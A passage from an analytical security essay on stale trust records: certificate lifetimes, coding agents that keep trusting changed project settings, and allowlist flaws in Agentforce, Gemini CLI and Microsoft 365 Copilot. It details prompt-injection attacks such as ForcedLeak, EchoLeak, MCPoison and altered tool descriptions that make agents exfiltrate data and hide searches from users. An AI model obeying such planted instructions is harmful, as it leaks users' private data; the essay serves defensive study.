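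The ballot's sponsors mainly argued that an authority confirms the facts in a certificate on the day of issue, and the longer the certificate lasts, the more likely those facts are to have changed. They cited the study by Ma and colleagues as evidence of the danger. They also argued that revocation can't make up for long lifetimes, because it works only if someone reports the problem, the authority revokes the certificate on time, and the browser learns of the revocation.

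A browser checks expiry by comparing the date in the certificate with its own clock, so an attacker has no query to block. Browsers can therefore reject expired certificates without the problems that ruled out fail-hard OCSP.

The ballot also limits how long an authority may rely on a test of domain control. Until March 2026, an authority that had tested a customer's control of a domain could issue that customer more certificates for up to 398 days without testing again. Someone who had sold the domain in the meantime could get a certificate that was already stale when issued. The study by Ma and colleagues didn't count such certificates.

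A certificate can be issued at the end of the reuse period, so the longest possible time between the test and the certificate's expiry is the sum of the two limits. The last column gives this sum.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Maximum reuse of a domain test | Longest time from test to expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
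| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

If the reuse period had stayed at 398 days, a 47-day certificate could still have depended at expiry on a test done 445 days earlier. Cutting the reuse period to 10 days removes more of the worst-case delay than cutting the lifetime does.

The new limits apply only to new certificates. Stanford University tells its web administrators that older ones keep working until they expire. A 398-day certificate issued just before the March 2026 deadline can therefore last until mid-April 2027.

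### Six-day certificates and stolen keys

Let's Encrypt has issued 90-day certificates since 2015. It chose that length to encourage automation while leaving manual renewal possible, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, and it will move to 45 days by February 2028. It is also reducing how long it reuses domain tests from 30 days to seven hours, according to Linuxiac's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days by 2028*.

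Since January 2026, any Let's Encrypt customer has also been able to choose a certificate that lasts 160 hours, a little under a week. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives the unreliability of revocation as a main reason. Let's Encrypt has no plans to make this lifetime the default, but requires it for certificates that name an IP address, because addresses change hands more often than domains.

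The benefit is easy to estimate for a stolen key. If a certificate lasts for time L and the theft is equally likely at any moment, the thief has on average half the lifetime left:

mean exposure = L / 2

| Certificate lifetime | Mean exposure | Longest exposure | Certificates needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 199 days | 398 days | 0.9 |
| 200 days | 100 days | 200 days | 1.8 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 4.1 |
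| 47 days | 23.5 days | 47 days | 7.8 |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours | 55 |

Assuming that keys are stolen at a random moment in a certificate's lifetime may understate the exposure. In the study by Ma and colleagues, nearly all the key thefts came within 90 days of issue, and the median exposure was 398 days, the maximum lifetime. But over 65% of those cases came from the GoDaddy breach, so thefts in general may not follow the same pattern.

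The calculation also assumes that the owner creates a new private key at each renewal. If the server keeps its old key, the thief's copy also works with the new certificate. A thief who still has access to the server can copy each new key, just as an attacker can poison a cache again after each expiry.

### Outages and automation

A forgotten renewal can take a service offline even when nothing has been stolen. On 31 August 2026, some customers lost access to Microsoft 365, apparently because Microsoft had let a certificate expire, according to *EX1464935* (Born's Tech and Windows World, 2026). Such failures can cost a company more than $250,000, according to a DigiCert study reported in *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026). DigiCert sells certificates and tools to manage them, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure.

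Nobody will want to renew certificates by hand every month, so most renewals will go through ACME, a protocol that lets a server prove control of its domain and collect a new certificate without human help. Once renewal is automated, the number of renewals matters less than the time available to fix a failed one. In *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, Ristić (2026) notes that a site that replaces 47-day certificates after 30 days has about two weeks to fix a problem. Replacing seven-day certificates after four days leaves three days, and a weekend can reduce that to about one. Ristić favours short lifetimes but thinks sites will need very reliable automation and constant monitoring.

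A maximum lifetime of seven days may become compulsory for some certificates. Browser makers are preparing a new type designed to withstand quantum computers, and Apple has said it will apply that limit to these certificates.

Very short lifetimes also bring back some of the dependence on certificate authorities that made fail-hard OCSP unacceptable. If an authority stopped working for a week, every site using its six-day certificates would have to switch to another authority or go offline. But sites would usually have more time to respond than under fail-hard OCSP, which can break a site within minutes of an outage. A site with three days left on its certificate has three days to switch.

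### Revocation that works in Firefox

Firefox now provides good evidence that revocation can work, which partly undercuts the case for short certificate lifetimes. Its CRLite system downloads a compressed record of every revoked certificate in the Certificate Transparency logs and updates it every 12 hours. The browser checks each new connection against its own copy, so it sends no query that could reveal the user's browsing to a certificate authority or be blocked by an attacker.

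An earlier version of CRLite needed too much bandwidth for general use, but better compression has cut the current one to about 300 kB a day on average. That is a thousandth of what downloading the full revocation lists every day would take, and half the size of Chrome's list. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to stop OCSP checks for ordinary certificates in Firefox 142. As CRLite took over, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla has since begun extending CRLite to Firefox for Android.

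Suppose a site's owner notices a stolen key after two days, the authority takes another day to revoke the certificate, and the update reaches Firefox 12 hours later. The thief has had 3.5 days to use the key, however long the certificate had left to run. That is far shorter than the 23.5-day average for a 47-day certificate and about the same as the 80-hour average for a six-day one.

But CRLite can't help if nobody reports the problem. The buyer of a domain may not know that the seller still has a valid certificate, and a company that changes provider may not think about the key its old provider still has. In both cases, expiry eventually makes the certificate invalid even if nobody notices the problem.

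Firefox also has to wait for authorities to act, and they can be slow. The Forum's rules require them to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in some circumstances, but the ballot's sponsors complained that this doesn't reliably happen. In October 2026 GoDaddy revoked 404,607 certificates over policy errors (Ahmed, 2026, *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors*), about a tenth of all the revocations Mozilla had counted in 2025. Mozilla's public compliance tracker has an entry, *GoDaddy*, opened the same month, about delayed revocation.

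Mozilla voted for the 47-day limit while it was introducing CRLite, partly because CRLite can drop revoked certificates from its download once they expire. For software other than browsers, expiry matters more. Ma and colleagues found that command-line tools such as curl, and the libraries that programs use to call online services, generally don't check for revocation by default. An agent that connects to its tools through one of these libraries will keep accepting a revoked certificate until it expires.

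## Coding agents that keep trusting a project after it changes

When a developer first opens a project folder, a coding agent asks whether to trust it and stores the answer. Unlike a certificate, this record usually doesn't expire, even though other people may keep changing the files in the folder for years.

Most programmers share code through a *repository*, a project folder whose history the program Git records. A contributor saves a set of changes as a *commit*, and colleagues download new commits by *pulling* them. Outsiders usually propose changes in a *pull request*, which someone on the project reviews before merging. A developer on a busy project may pull dozens of commits in a morning without reading any of them.

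### Settings that start programs

Some files in a repository configure the developers' tools. For example, a team that wants its coding agents to query a database can commit the definition of an MCP server, which specifies the server's name and the command that starts it. A local MCP server is an ordinary program on the developer's machine. The agent has to start the server to get its list of tools, so the program runs when the agent opens the project, even if the model never uses the server.

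Settings can also define *hooks*, commands that the agent runs at fixed moments, such as the start of a session. Other settings approve tools in advance, add to the model's instructions or set environment variables, which are values that programs read when they start. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, any of these files can start a program, widen the agent's permissions, redirect its traffic or change its instructions.

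A program started this way avoids most of the pipeline's checks. Permission rules and action classifiers review the model's proposed actions, and starting the server wasn't one of them. In tests for Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), code from a trusted repository ran in both Codex and Claude Code before the user had typed anything. Codex runs the model's commands in a *sandbox*, which limits the files and network connections they can reach. But according to *Before the First Prompt* (2026), a blog post about Datadog's findings, Codex starts MCP servers outside the sandbox, with the agent's own privileges.

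The trust prompt is therefore the main safeguard. If the user accepts, the settings load; if not, the agent typically offers only a limited mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves an acceptance for each folder, except the user's home directory, where trust lasts for one session.

### MCPoison: an approval attached to a name

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used to ask the user to approve each MCP server in a project only once, and it attached the approval to the server's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor didn't check whether the command behind the name had changed. Check Point called the flaw MCPoison.

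An attacker with write access to a shared repository could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change the server's command but keep its name. Cursor would run the new command without asking each time the colleague opened the project. Web caches have the same weakness when they leave part of a request out of the cache key.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. They found that any change to a server's definition, even an added space, now triggered a prompt, and the changed server couldn't run until the user approved it.

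MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, gives this flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. The score would be higher if the attack didn't require privileged access. The attacker needs either write permission on a repository branch the victim uses or a way to write files on the victim's machine.

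The corrected version checks the server's definition, but it may have the same gap as Claude Code's saved command rules. In Check Point's demonstration, the replacement command ran a separate script file, which an attacker could presumably edit later without changing the definition.

### Approvals attached to a folder

In February 2026 Mindgard, which sells security testing, reported a similar problem in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In each case the user trusts a folder while its settings are harmless. Someone then puts a new command in the settings, and when the user pulls the change and reopens the agent, it runs the command without asking.

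In Claude Code, Mindgard changed the command behind an approved server name, much as Check Point had done in Cursor, and found nine other ways to exploit the same gap. In Codex, a project's settings can also change the sandbox mode and the rules for requesting approval, so one stale approval could weaken the checks on everything the model does afterwards. Gemini CLI's trust prompt listed the project's MCP servers but didn't reappear when the list changed.

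All three companies closed the reports without accepting them as vulnerabilities. Anthropic classed its report as informative, OpenAI classed its report as informational, and Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Everyone agrees on what the software does but not on what the user approved. If the user approved only what was in the folder that day, the trust record goes stale when the settings change. The record stays correct if the user also approved whatever the folder might later contain, but that approval is very broad.

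The companies' arguments come from Mindgard's account of the exchange, so they may have put their case more fully than it appears here.

### Whether users agreed to later changes

Anthropic's position was that trusting a folder includes trusting the repository's later contents. A good argument for this is that developers run a project's code anyway. A contributor who can change the agent's settings can usually change the project's tests too, and a colleague may run those. Asking users to approve the changed settings would still leave the attacker other ways in.

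But a developer can read the changes before choosing to run the tests, whereas an MCP server starts when the developer opens the agent, perhaps to read those changes. In Codex, tests started by the model would also run inside the sandbox, while the server runs outside it.

Mindgard objects that the user sees one set of files at one moment, and that the prompt doesn't mention future commits or contributors. A contractor who joins in July benefits from an approval that a colleague gave in January. The number of contributors matters a great deal here. Suppose each person with write access has a 0.5% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. On a project with 20 such people, the chance that at least one account falls into the wrong hands is:

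1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095

That is almost one in ten, compared with one in a hundred for a two-person project. The user who accepted the prompt could not limit trust to the people who were on the project at the time, though most thieves might never touch the agent's settings.

The wording of Claude Code's prompt also supports Mindgard's argument. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, an earlier prompt warned about the project's MCP servers and let the user continue without them. Claude Code 2.1 replaced it with a general "Quick safety check" that doesn't mention MCP. It is hard to argue that users knowingly accepted future servers when the prompt doesn't mention the current ones.

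Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for a project's servers, though some sessions skip it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code ignores approvals committed to a repository until the user trusts the folder, so a newly cloned repository can't approve its own servers. This protects someone opening an unfamiliar project, but it may not help on a project the user already trusts, where a later commit could perhaps add both a server and its approval.

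Repo, an older Google tool for managing Android's source code, also relies on trust in a source. It can download hooks for a project. According to Google's documentation, repo asks the user to approve hooks only once if they come over a secure connection, but asks again after each update if the connection is insecure. A secure connection prevents an outsider from altering the download, but doesn't protect against a contributor who has altered the original.

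Mindgard is right that current prompts don't make the scope of an approval clear. If companies want an approval to cover every future change by every contributor, they could at least say so in the prompt. Users would then better understand what they were approving, but the changed settings would be no safer.

### Whether code review is enough

Anthropic also expected users to rely on pull requests and code review to catch harmful changes. There is some evidence that this works. On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests to unrelated projects in 74 minutes, most of them adding a malicious MCP server to a project's settings. When Fogel checked for *Deadbugz* (2026), none of the requests had been merged, 19 were closed and four were still open.

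A stranger sending similar changes to many projects is a fairly easy case, though. In a harder case from Mindgard, a pull request touches forty files and changes a single word in the agent's settings. The reviewer has to notice the word and know that this setting starts a program. If the request comes from a colleague's stolen account, the reviewer has less reason to look closely.

Sometimes the program can run before the review. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes an open-source maintainer who trusts their own project folder to use Claude Code, and months later reviews other people's pull requests. If the maintainer downloads a stranger's pull request into that folder and opens Claude Code to help review it, the stranger's settings may load immediately. The stranger doesn't need write access to the main project. MCPoison received a lower severity score because it required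 that access.

Other changes may never reach a reviewer, because a software package can write to the project folder during installation without anyone making a commit. Datadog mentions three malicious packages that added Claude Code hooks to projects, and these hooks ran each time a developer reopened the project.

GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated tasks, handles the timing problem by separating approval to run from approval to merge. When an outsider sends a pull request, a maintainer may have to approve it before any of its tasks run. GitHub also tells maintainers to be especially careful about changes to the files that define those tasks. A coding agent that loads changed settings without asking gives the maintainer no chance to review them first.

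Code review is useful, but it can't replace a check in the agent, because the agent may run a program before anyone has reviewed it.

### Whether repeated prompts would tire users

OpenAI argued that asking users again after every change would cause approval fatigue, especially if several tools each asked separately. The concern is reasonable because Anthropic has found that users approve nearly all permission prompts. Mindgard replied that projects rarely change these settings, so in most weeks a user would see no extra prompts.

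Developers would probably see few extra prompts. A developer with ten projects, each changing its agent settings four times a year, would see 40 more a year, or less than one a week. If four tools each prompted for every change, the total would be 160, or about three a week, but it would usually be lower because each agent has its own settings files.

However, developers can still get into the habit of approving a prompt they rarely see. If one change in 1,000 is malicious, a developer who sees 40 prompts a year will see a malicious change about once every 25 years. By then they will have approved hundreds of harmless ones. Mindgard's proposed prompt would show what had changed and who committed it, which should help, but many users would probably approve the malicious change anyway.

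OpenAI's Codex partly addresses this problem for hooks. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex stores a hash of each hook's definition when the user approves it and skips any new or changed hook until the user reviews it. A user who ignores the warning stays safe because the hook doesn't run, and the rest of Codex keeps working. The review doesn't protect a user who approves a hook without reading it.

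### What the companies have changed

Codex began hashing hook definitions in version 0.129.0, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. Datadog Security Labs presumes that OpenAI introduced the review because of the risk from malicious hooks. In version 0.147.0, released in August 2026, trusting a folder still started all its MCP servers without a separate review.

It is hard to see why changed hooks should need a new approval but changed servers shouldn't. Both can start programs on the user's machine, and OpenAI's argument about approval fatigue applies equally to each. Requiring a new approval for changed servers may also take little technical work, since Mindgard found that Codex already calculates a fingerprint of the project's settings but doesn't use it to cancel an old approval.

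Gemini CLI has a similar inconsistency. According to Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*, the program fingerprints each project hook and warns the user if the hook's name or command changes, for example after a pull. Google may have added this check before Mindgard's report rather than in response.

| Agent | When a project hook changes | When an MCP server's command changes |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Skips the hook until the user reviews it | Starts the server without asking (August 2026) |
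| Gemini CLI | Warns the user before the hook runs | Started the server without asking (February 2026) |
| Claude Code | No equivalent review (August 2026) | Started the server without asking (February 2026) |

There is no clear sign that Anthropic or Google has since changed how its agent handles an altered server command. Cursor and Microsoft's editor, VS Code, both prompt users for approval again when a server's definition changes, which suggests that the check is practical.

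### What a fingerprint should cover

Mindgard proposes that when the user approves a folder, the agent hash the relevant settings files and any files they refer to, such as hook scripts. The agent would store the hashes with the approval and recalculate them at the start of each session. If a hash differed, the agent would show the user the change and wait for a new approval before running the affected command.

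Deciding which files to include is difficult. Codex's hook review covers only the hook's definition, so someone can change the script that an approved hook runs without triggering a new review. Mindgard's design would catch that change if it hashed the script, but the script may load other files, and those may load still more. A command can also download the latest version of a package, so the code it runs can change while every file in the repository stays the same.

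Datadog's test of Claude Code shows how hard it is to decide which changes a trust check should cover. Claude Code runs Git at startup to gather project information. A setting in the repository could change where Claude Code looked for Git, so that it ran a program from the repository instead. The setting didn't define a hook or an MCP server, and it didn't name the program. Hashing the settings file would reveal the added setting, but if the user had already approved that setting, a later change to the program could go unnoticed.

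Mindgard includes environment variables among the risky settings, but the three files it names for hashing don't include the one Datadog used. An engineer who hashed only those three would miss this attack.

The agent could instead hash the whole repository, but then every commit would require a new approval, and OpenAI's objection about fatigue would be correct. It is more practical to hash all the agent's settings and any scripts they name directly, and accept that some changes will get through. The remaining risk depends on what a program can reach once it starts. Datadog recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. That advice also makes sense for a familiar project with many contributors, though it is less convenient there because developers often need those credentials to work.

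### Tool descriptions altered after approval

Fingerprints of local files can't detect a change on a remote server. The local settings for a remote MCP server may contain little more than its web address, and the agent fetches the tool descriptions from the server. The model reads those descriptions to decide which tools to use and how, so they are a convenient place for a prompt injection.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with an agent connected to two servers. One was a trusted server for sending and reading WhatsApp messages. The other, run by the researchers as the attacker, offered a tool that returned a random fact. The user saw a harmless description and approved the tool. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description containing instructions about WhatsApp messages. Some agents showed users a tool's description at first but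 didn't tell them when it changed.

The altered description made the agent send the user's message history to the attacker through the trusted WhatsApp server. The agent never had to call the random-fact tool, so a check on calls to that tool would have found nothing. Isolating the malicious server in a sandbox wouldn't have helped either, because the server only had to supply text.

The user still had to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation window showed only a phone number and a short greeting, with the stolen messages out of sight to the right. A careful user might have noticed the unfamiliar number, but many people recognise their contacts by name and would have had little reason to suspect the WhatsApp tool they had chosen to trust.

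Requiring a new approval whenever a tool description changes would block this version of the attack, but not a second version in which Invariant Labs put the instructions in an ordinary WhatsApp message to the user. The agent read the message and leaked the user's contacts, with no malicious server involved. The researchers found this version harder to achieve and had to adapt the wording, possibly because models give more weight to tool descriptions than to the data tools return.

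The malicious server in the August 2026 pull requests also changed its descriptions. It offered two working tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. After three tool calls, it began sending instructions to look for passwords and keys and to hide the search from the user. Someone who tested the server once or twice before approving it would have seen nothing wrong.

Fogel recommends storing a fingerprint of the tool definitions at approval and requiring a new approval before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions. The agent would have to compare fingerprints each time it received new definitions. Comparing them only at the start of a session, as Mindgard proposes for settings files, would miss a change made after the third call.

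Even then, the fingerprint would cover only the description. The operator of a remote server can change what the tool does with the data it receives without changing the description. The agent can't inspect the server's code, so the user has to trust the operator or limit the data the tool receives.

### Automated runs with no prompt

Many teams run coding agents automatically, for example to review each new pull request, so nobody is present to answer a trust prompt. Until April 2026, Gemini CLI trusted the folder whenever it ran without a user.

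According to GitHub's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a stranger could submit a pull request containing malicious environment variables, and Gemini CLI would load them when it reviewed the request. The stranger's code could then run on the machine doing the review. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 10.0, the maximum. Unlike the MCPoison attacker, the stranger needed neither special access nor a user's approval.

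Google fixed this flaw two months after Mindgard's report on the interactive version of the same program, which Google had declined to change. The two decisions are consistent if trust applies to the folder, because a user had approved the folder at some point in the interactive case and nobody had in an automated run. If trust should apply to the folder's contents, both cases have the same problem, because the program runs settings nobody has approved.

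Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has ignored a folder's settings in automated runs unless the operator marks the folder as trusted by setting an environment variable in the *workflow*, the file that defines the automated task. Google accepted that some existing workflows would stop loading their project settings until someone updated them.

The new default is much safer, but the variable is a trust record with a very broad scope. Once an operator adds it to a workflow, it applies to every later run, whatever the pull request contains. The advisory recommends setting it in workflows that handle only trusted contributions. For workflows that handle untrusted ones, it recommends following Google's guidance on protecting the workflow before setting the variable. Safety in those workflows then depends on the other protections, such as limits on which commands the agent may run. The same update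 also fixed one of those limits, because in one mode Gemini CLI had been ignoring the details of its list of permitted commands.

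## Allowlists in Salesforce Agentforce and Gemini CLI

An *allowlist* names the commands, websites or tools that software may use without asking for approval. In 2025, Gemini CLI's list of permitted commands had a flaw that let other commands through once a user had approved a single harmless one. That summer, researchers found that Salesforce's list of permitted web domains included one that anybody could buy. The Salesforce entry was stale, while the Gemini CLI approval was too broad, so neither company's fix would have solved the other's problem.

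### ForcedLeak and the lapsed domain

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with those records. In July 2025 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found a flaw that let a stranger steal customer data by filling in a web form. Noma named it ForcedLeak. Its severity score was initially 9.1 out of 10 and later 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

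The form came from Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that companies use on their websites and at trade shows. When someone fills in the form, Salesforce saves the answers as a new *lead* (a potential customer). Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*, describes how planted text got past each layer of protection.

Salesforce could have stopped the attack earlier, at the form, by scanning the description field for instructions aimed at an agent. That field accepted 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words, while the name, company and email fields accepted only 40 to 80. A lower limit would probably not have helped much, because Noma's planted text was under 500 characters, about the length of a genuine enquiry.

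The next layer was the limit on what the agent would discuss. Noma asked it what colour red and yellow make, and it answered "Orange". Noma concluded that the agent would follow other instructions unrelated to its job. But a stricter limit might not have prevented the theft, since the planted text asked for the email addresses of the company's leads, which is a normal request in sales software.

The planted text had no effect until an employee asked the agent to look up the new lead, answer its questions and draft a reply. This was a routine use of the agent, so the employee had no reason to be suspicious. The agent read the planted text along with the request and followed both. Tighter permissions would have helped, because the agent needed only one person's address to reply to the lead but could look up everyone's.

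The planted text contained an instruction for the agent to end its answer with an image whose web address included the stolen data. When a browser loads an image, it sends the full address to the image's server, and whoever runs that server can read the data in its logs. Salesforce's last layer of defense against this was a *Content Security Policy*, a list of the places from which the browser may load a page's content. For images, the policy had 22 domain entries, most apparently for Salesforce or Slack, which Salesforce owns.

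One of those domains had expired. Noma bought it for $5, and the browser sent the data there. The browser applied the policy correctly, because the policy identified destinations by name and the name still matched. TLS wouldn't have flagged the change of owner either, since the new owner of a domain can get a valid certificate for it.

Noma says the theft would have been impossible without bypassing this policy. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, describes the flaw as a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", meaning an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. An agent that handles sales enquiries needs the first two, so preventing the theft depended on the outbound filter.

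The policy also allowed images from any address under a domain that Amazon's cloud service uses for its customers' files. Anyone can rent space there, so an attacker might have been able to get the data past the filter without buying the lapsed domain.

### Another list of trusted addresses

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. Salesforce began enforcing a feature called Trusted URLs on 8 September, according to *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025). By the time Noma published its findings on 25 September, Salesforce had also regained control of the lapsed domain.

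Salesforce's Trusted URLs allowlist prevents agents from sending output to any outside address the customer's administrators haven't listed. Administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

The repair closed the hole that Noma had used, but it relies on another allowlist that someone must keep current. Noma's report says the new controls ensure that Salesforce's trusted domains are "appropriately maintained". Customers seem to be responsible for maintaining the entries they add. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, which covers one of its newer agents, tells the administrator to enter a name and an address and click Save. None of the steps sets an expiry date or checks who owns the domain.

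Suppose a company hires a survey firm and adds the firm's domain to its allowlist. Two years later the firm closes and its domain lapses. The administrator who added the entry may have left by then, and none of these events would prompt a successor to remove it. Anyone who bought the domain would then own an allowlisted domain, as Noma did.

The new arrangement is still an improvement, because a stale entry on one customer's list doesn't expose the others. If 1,000 customers each list ten outside domains, and one domain in 1,000 lapses each year, about ten customers a year end up with a stale entry. A lapsed domain on Salesforce's shared list could expose every customer that used the affected features. An attacker would also have to find out which domains a particular customer trusts, whereas anyone using a site can read its Content Security Policy, because the site sends it to the browser.

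To reduce the risk further, PromptArmor, a security company, advises administrators to avoid wildcard entries for sites where strangers can post material, and to forbid images from a listed domain unless the agent needs to show them. Forbidding images would stop an attack like Noma's even if the domain had a new owner, because the browser would not load the image.

The list also covers only web addresses. In April 2026 Capsule Security reported that attackers could again use public forms to extract data through Agentforce, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026). This attack, PipeLeak, sent the data by email, so it didn't need a trusted web address. Claw Times, summarising other outlets' coverage, reports that Capsule found no cap on how much data the agent would send. Salesforce replied that it had fixed the scenario Capsule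 described, and that by default a person now has to confirm the emails an agent sends. That should help, but Anthropic's figures on how readily people approve permission prompts suggest that people will still approve some bad emails.

### One approval in Gemini CLI

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025. Two days later Tracebit, a security company, reported that the program could run an attacker's commands without asking the user.

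When Gemini CLI wants to run a command, the user can approve it once or for the rest of the session. In Tracebit's demonstration, the user downloads an unfamiliar project and asks the agent to explain it. The project includes a long, standard software licence with instructions hidden in it. An experienced programmer would recognise the licence and stop reading after a few words, but the model reads all of it. The instructions first make the agent ask to run a harmless text search. People often need several searches, so many would approve that command for the whole session.

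A command line can contain several commands, but Gemini CLI checked only the name of what it identified as the main one against its list of approvals. If a line began with the approved search and continued with other commands, the program ran all of them without asking. In the demonstration, the extra command sent the user's environment variables, which may include passwords and keys, to an outside server. A display flaw also hid that command, so the user saw only another search.

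The list of approvals lasted only until the user closed the program, far less than the life of even a six-day certificate. But the approval was too broad from the moment the user gave it, so the attacker didn't have to wait, and the whole attack took just two inputs from the user. Cutting the session to ten minutes would have changed very little. To prevent the attack, the approval would have had to expire after a single use, which would make the list pointless.

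Google first rated the report P2 for priority and S4 for severity, on scales where a lower number is more serious. It raised the rating to P1 and S1 on 23 July and released a fix in version 0.1.14 two days later. Tracebit published its account on 28 July, the same day Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce. Tracebit doesn't explain why Google changed the rating. In the month before the fix, though, several other people independently found the flaw in how the program matched commands, so an attacker was more likely to find it too.

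### Google's reply and the repaired list

Google reviewed a draft of Tracebit's account and replied that its security model centres on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing". Gemini CLI works with several sandboxing tools, and users who choose not to use one see a permanent red warning.

Google has a good point, because a sandbox can limit the damage from a harmful command that the program has misread, which a list of approvals cannot do. But Tracebit points out that Gemini CLI runs without a sandbox by default, and Tracebit's demonstration used that default with the red warning on screen. For anyone who kept the default settings, the approval prompt was the main protection. To prevent this kind of theft, a sandbox also has to restrict outgoing connections, because otherwise a command inside it can still send out any data it can read.

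After the fix, Gemini CLI displayed the extra command and asked the user to approve each additional program on the line. Identifying the separate programs was difficult, however. *Playing with Gemini CLI* (veganmosfet, September 2025) showed that when a command sat inside a conditional statement, Gemini CLI stored approval for the words of the statement and then allowed a different command inside the same kind of statement.

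Mint Security later found that Gemini CLI used a proper parser, which breaks a command into its grammatical parts, and refused to run combined commands automatically. Mint Security still found another way past the permissions. Tracebit looked at Codex and Claude Code in 2025, and neither appeared vulnerable to its attack. Both parsed commands more carefully, and their models were less likely to follow the planted instructions.

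Gemini CLI also lets users block particular commands, but Google warns that this feature relies on simple text matching and is "not a security mechanism". Google recommends listing the permitted commands instead, which is sensible because a blocklist must cover every way of writing each forbidden command. If an allowlist fails to match a harmless command, the user only sees an unnecessary prompt. This advantage disappears if the program matches loosely, as Gemini CLI did, and accepts commands that are not on the list.

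Google's *Execute shell commands* now describes "Allow always" as trusting a specific command for the rest of the session. If the program still stores only the command's name, as it did when Zhang and colleagues tested it, the approval covers any use of that command. A user who approves one search of a project's instructions would also approve a search of any file on the machine that the agent can read.

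### EchoLeak and permitted domains that relay data

An allowlist can let data out even when every domain on it still belongs to the right company. Aim Security demonstrated this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both published details on 11 June. SC Media reported that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

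The attacker only had to send an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's account of the attack, explains how the attack got past four protections. The attacker addressed the email's instructions to the human reader and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's prompt-injection detector passed it. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image whose address contained private data. Microsoft's software removed outside links and images from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the attacker had instructed it not to mention the email.

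The remaining obstacle was the browser's list of permitted image sources, which included Microsoft Teams but not the attacker's server. Teams had a service that would fetch any web address it was given. The browser requested the image through Teams, which forwarded the request, with the stolen data, to the attacker. Aim had also found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it was less useful because the employee first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site.

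A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another attack on the same product. It began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The attack relayed data through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which can look up an image from any address a user supplies. Copilot had a safeguard that turned images in its answers into harmless text, but it ran only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already requested the image.

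Bing's domain was on the list of permitted sources that Aim published in 2025. Microsoft had fixed the flaw Aim reported, but evidently either nobody checked whether other services on the list could also relay data, or the check missed Bing. Varonis recommends that companies review every permitted domain for services that fetch URLs supplied by users. Companies would have to repeat this review, because the owner of a permitted domain can add a service at any time.

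### What each kind of entry needs

The table compares how three protections would have worked against these attacks. It lists the two EchoLeak routes separately because exact matching affects them differently.

| Attack | Proof of current ownership | Exact matching | Limits on what may be sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Would have blocked it | No help, because the new owner had the right name | Could have blocked it |
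| Gemini CLI | Doesn't apply | Would have triggered a prompt for the extra command | Could have blocked the theft, but not damage to files |
| EchoLeak through SharePoint | No help | Would have blocked the attacker's site if the list named only the company's own | Could have blocked it |
| EchoLeak through Teams | No help | Would have helped only if the list left out the relay service | Could have blocked it |

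The software could do a basic check of a domain's ownership with little effort by using the creation date in the public registration record, as Ma and colleagues did to find domains with new owners. If an administrator added a domain in March 2025 and the record now gives a creation date of June 2026, the domain has lapsed since the approval, and the software could suspend the entry until somebody reviews it. Like their study, this check would miss domains sold directly to a new owner. For domains that a company owns itself, it is simpler to keep paying for the registration until the domain is off every allowlist.

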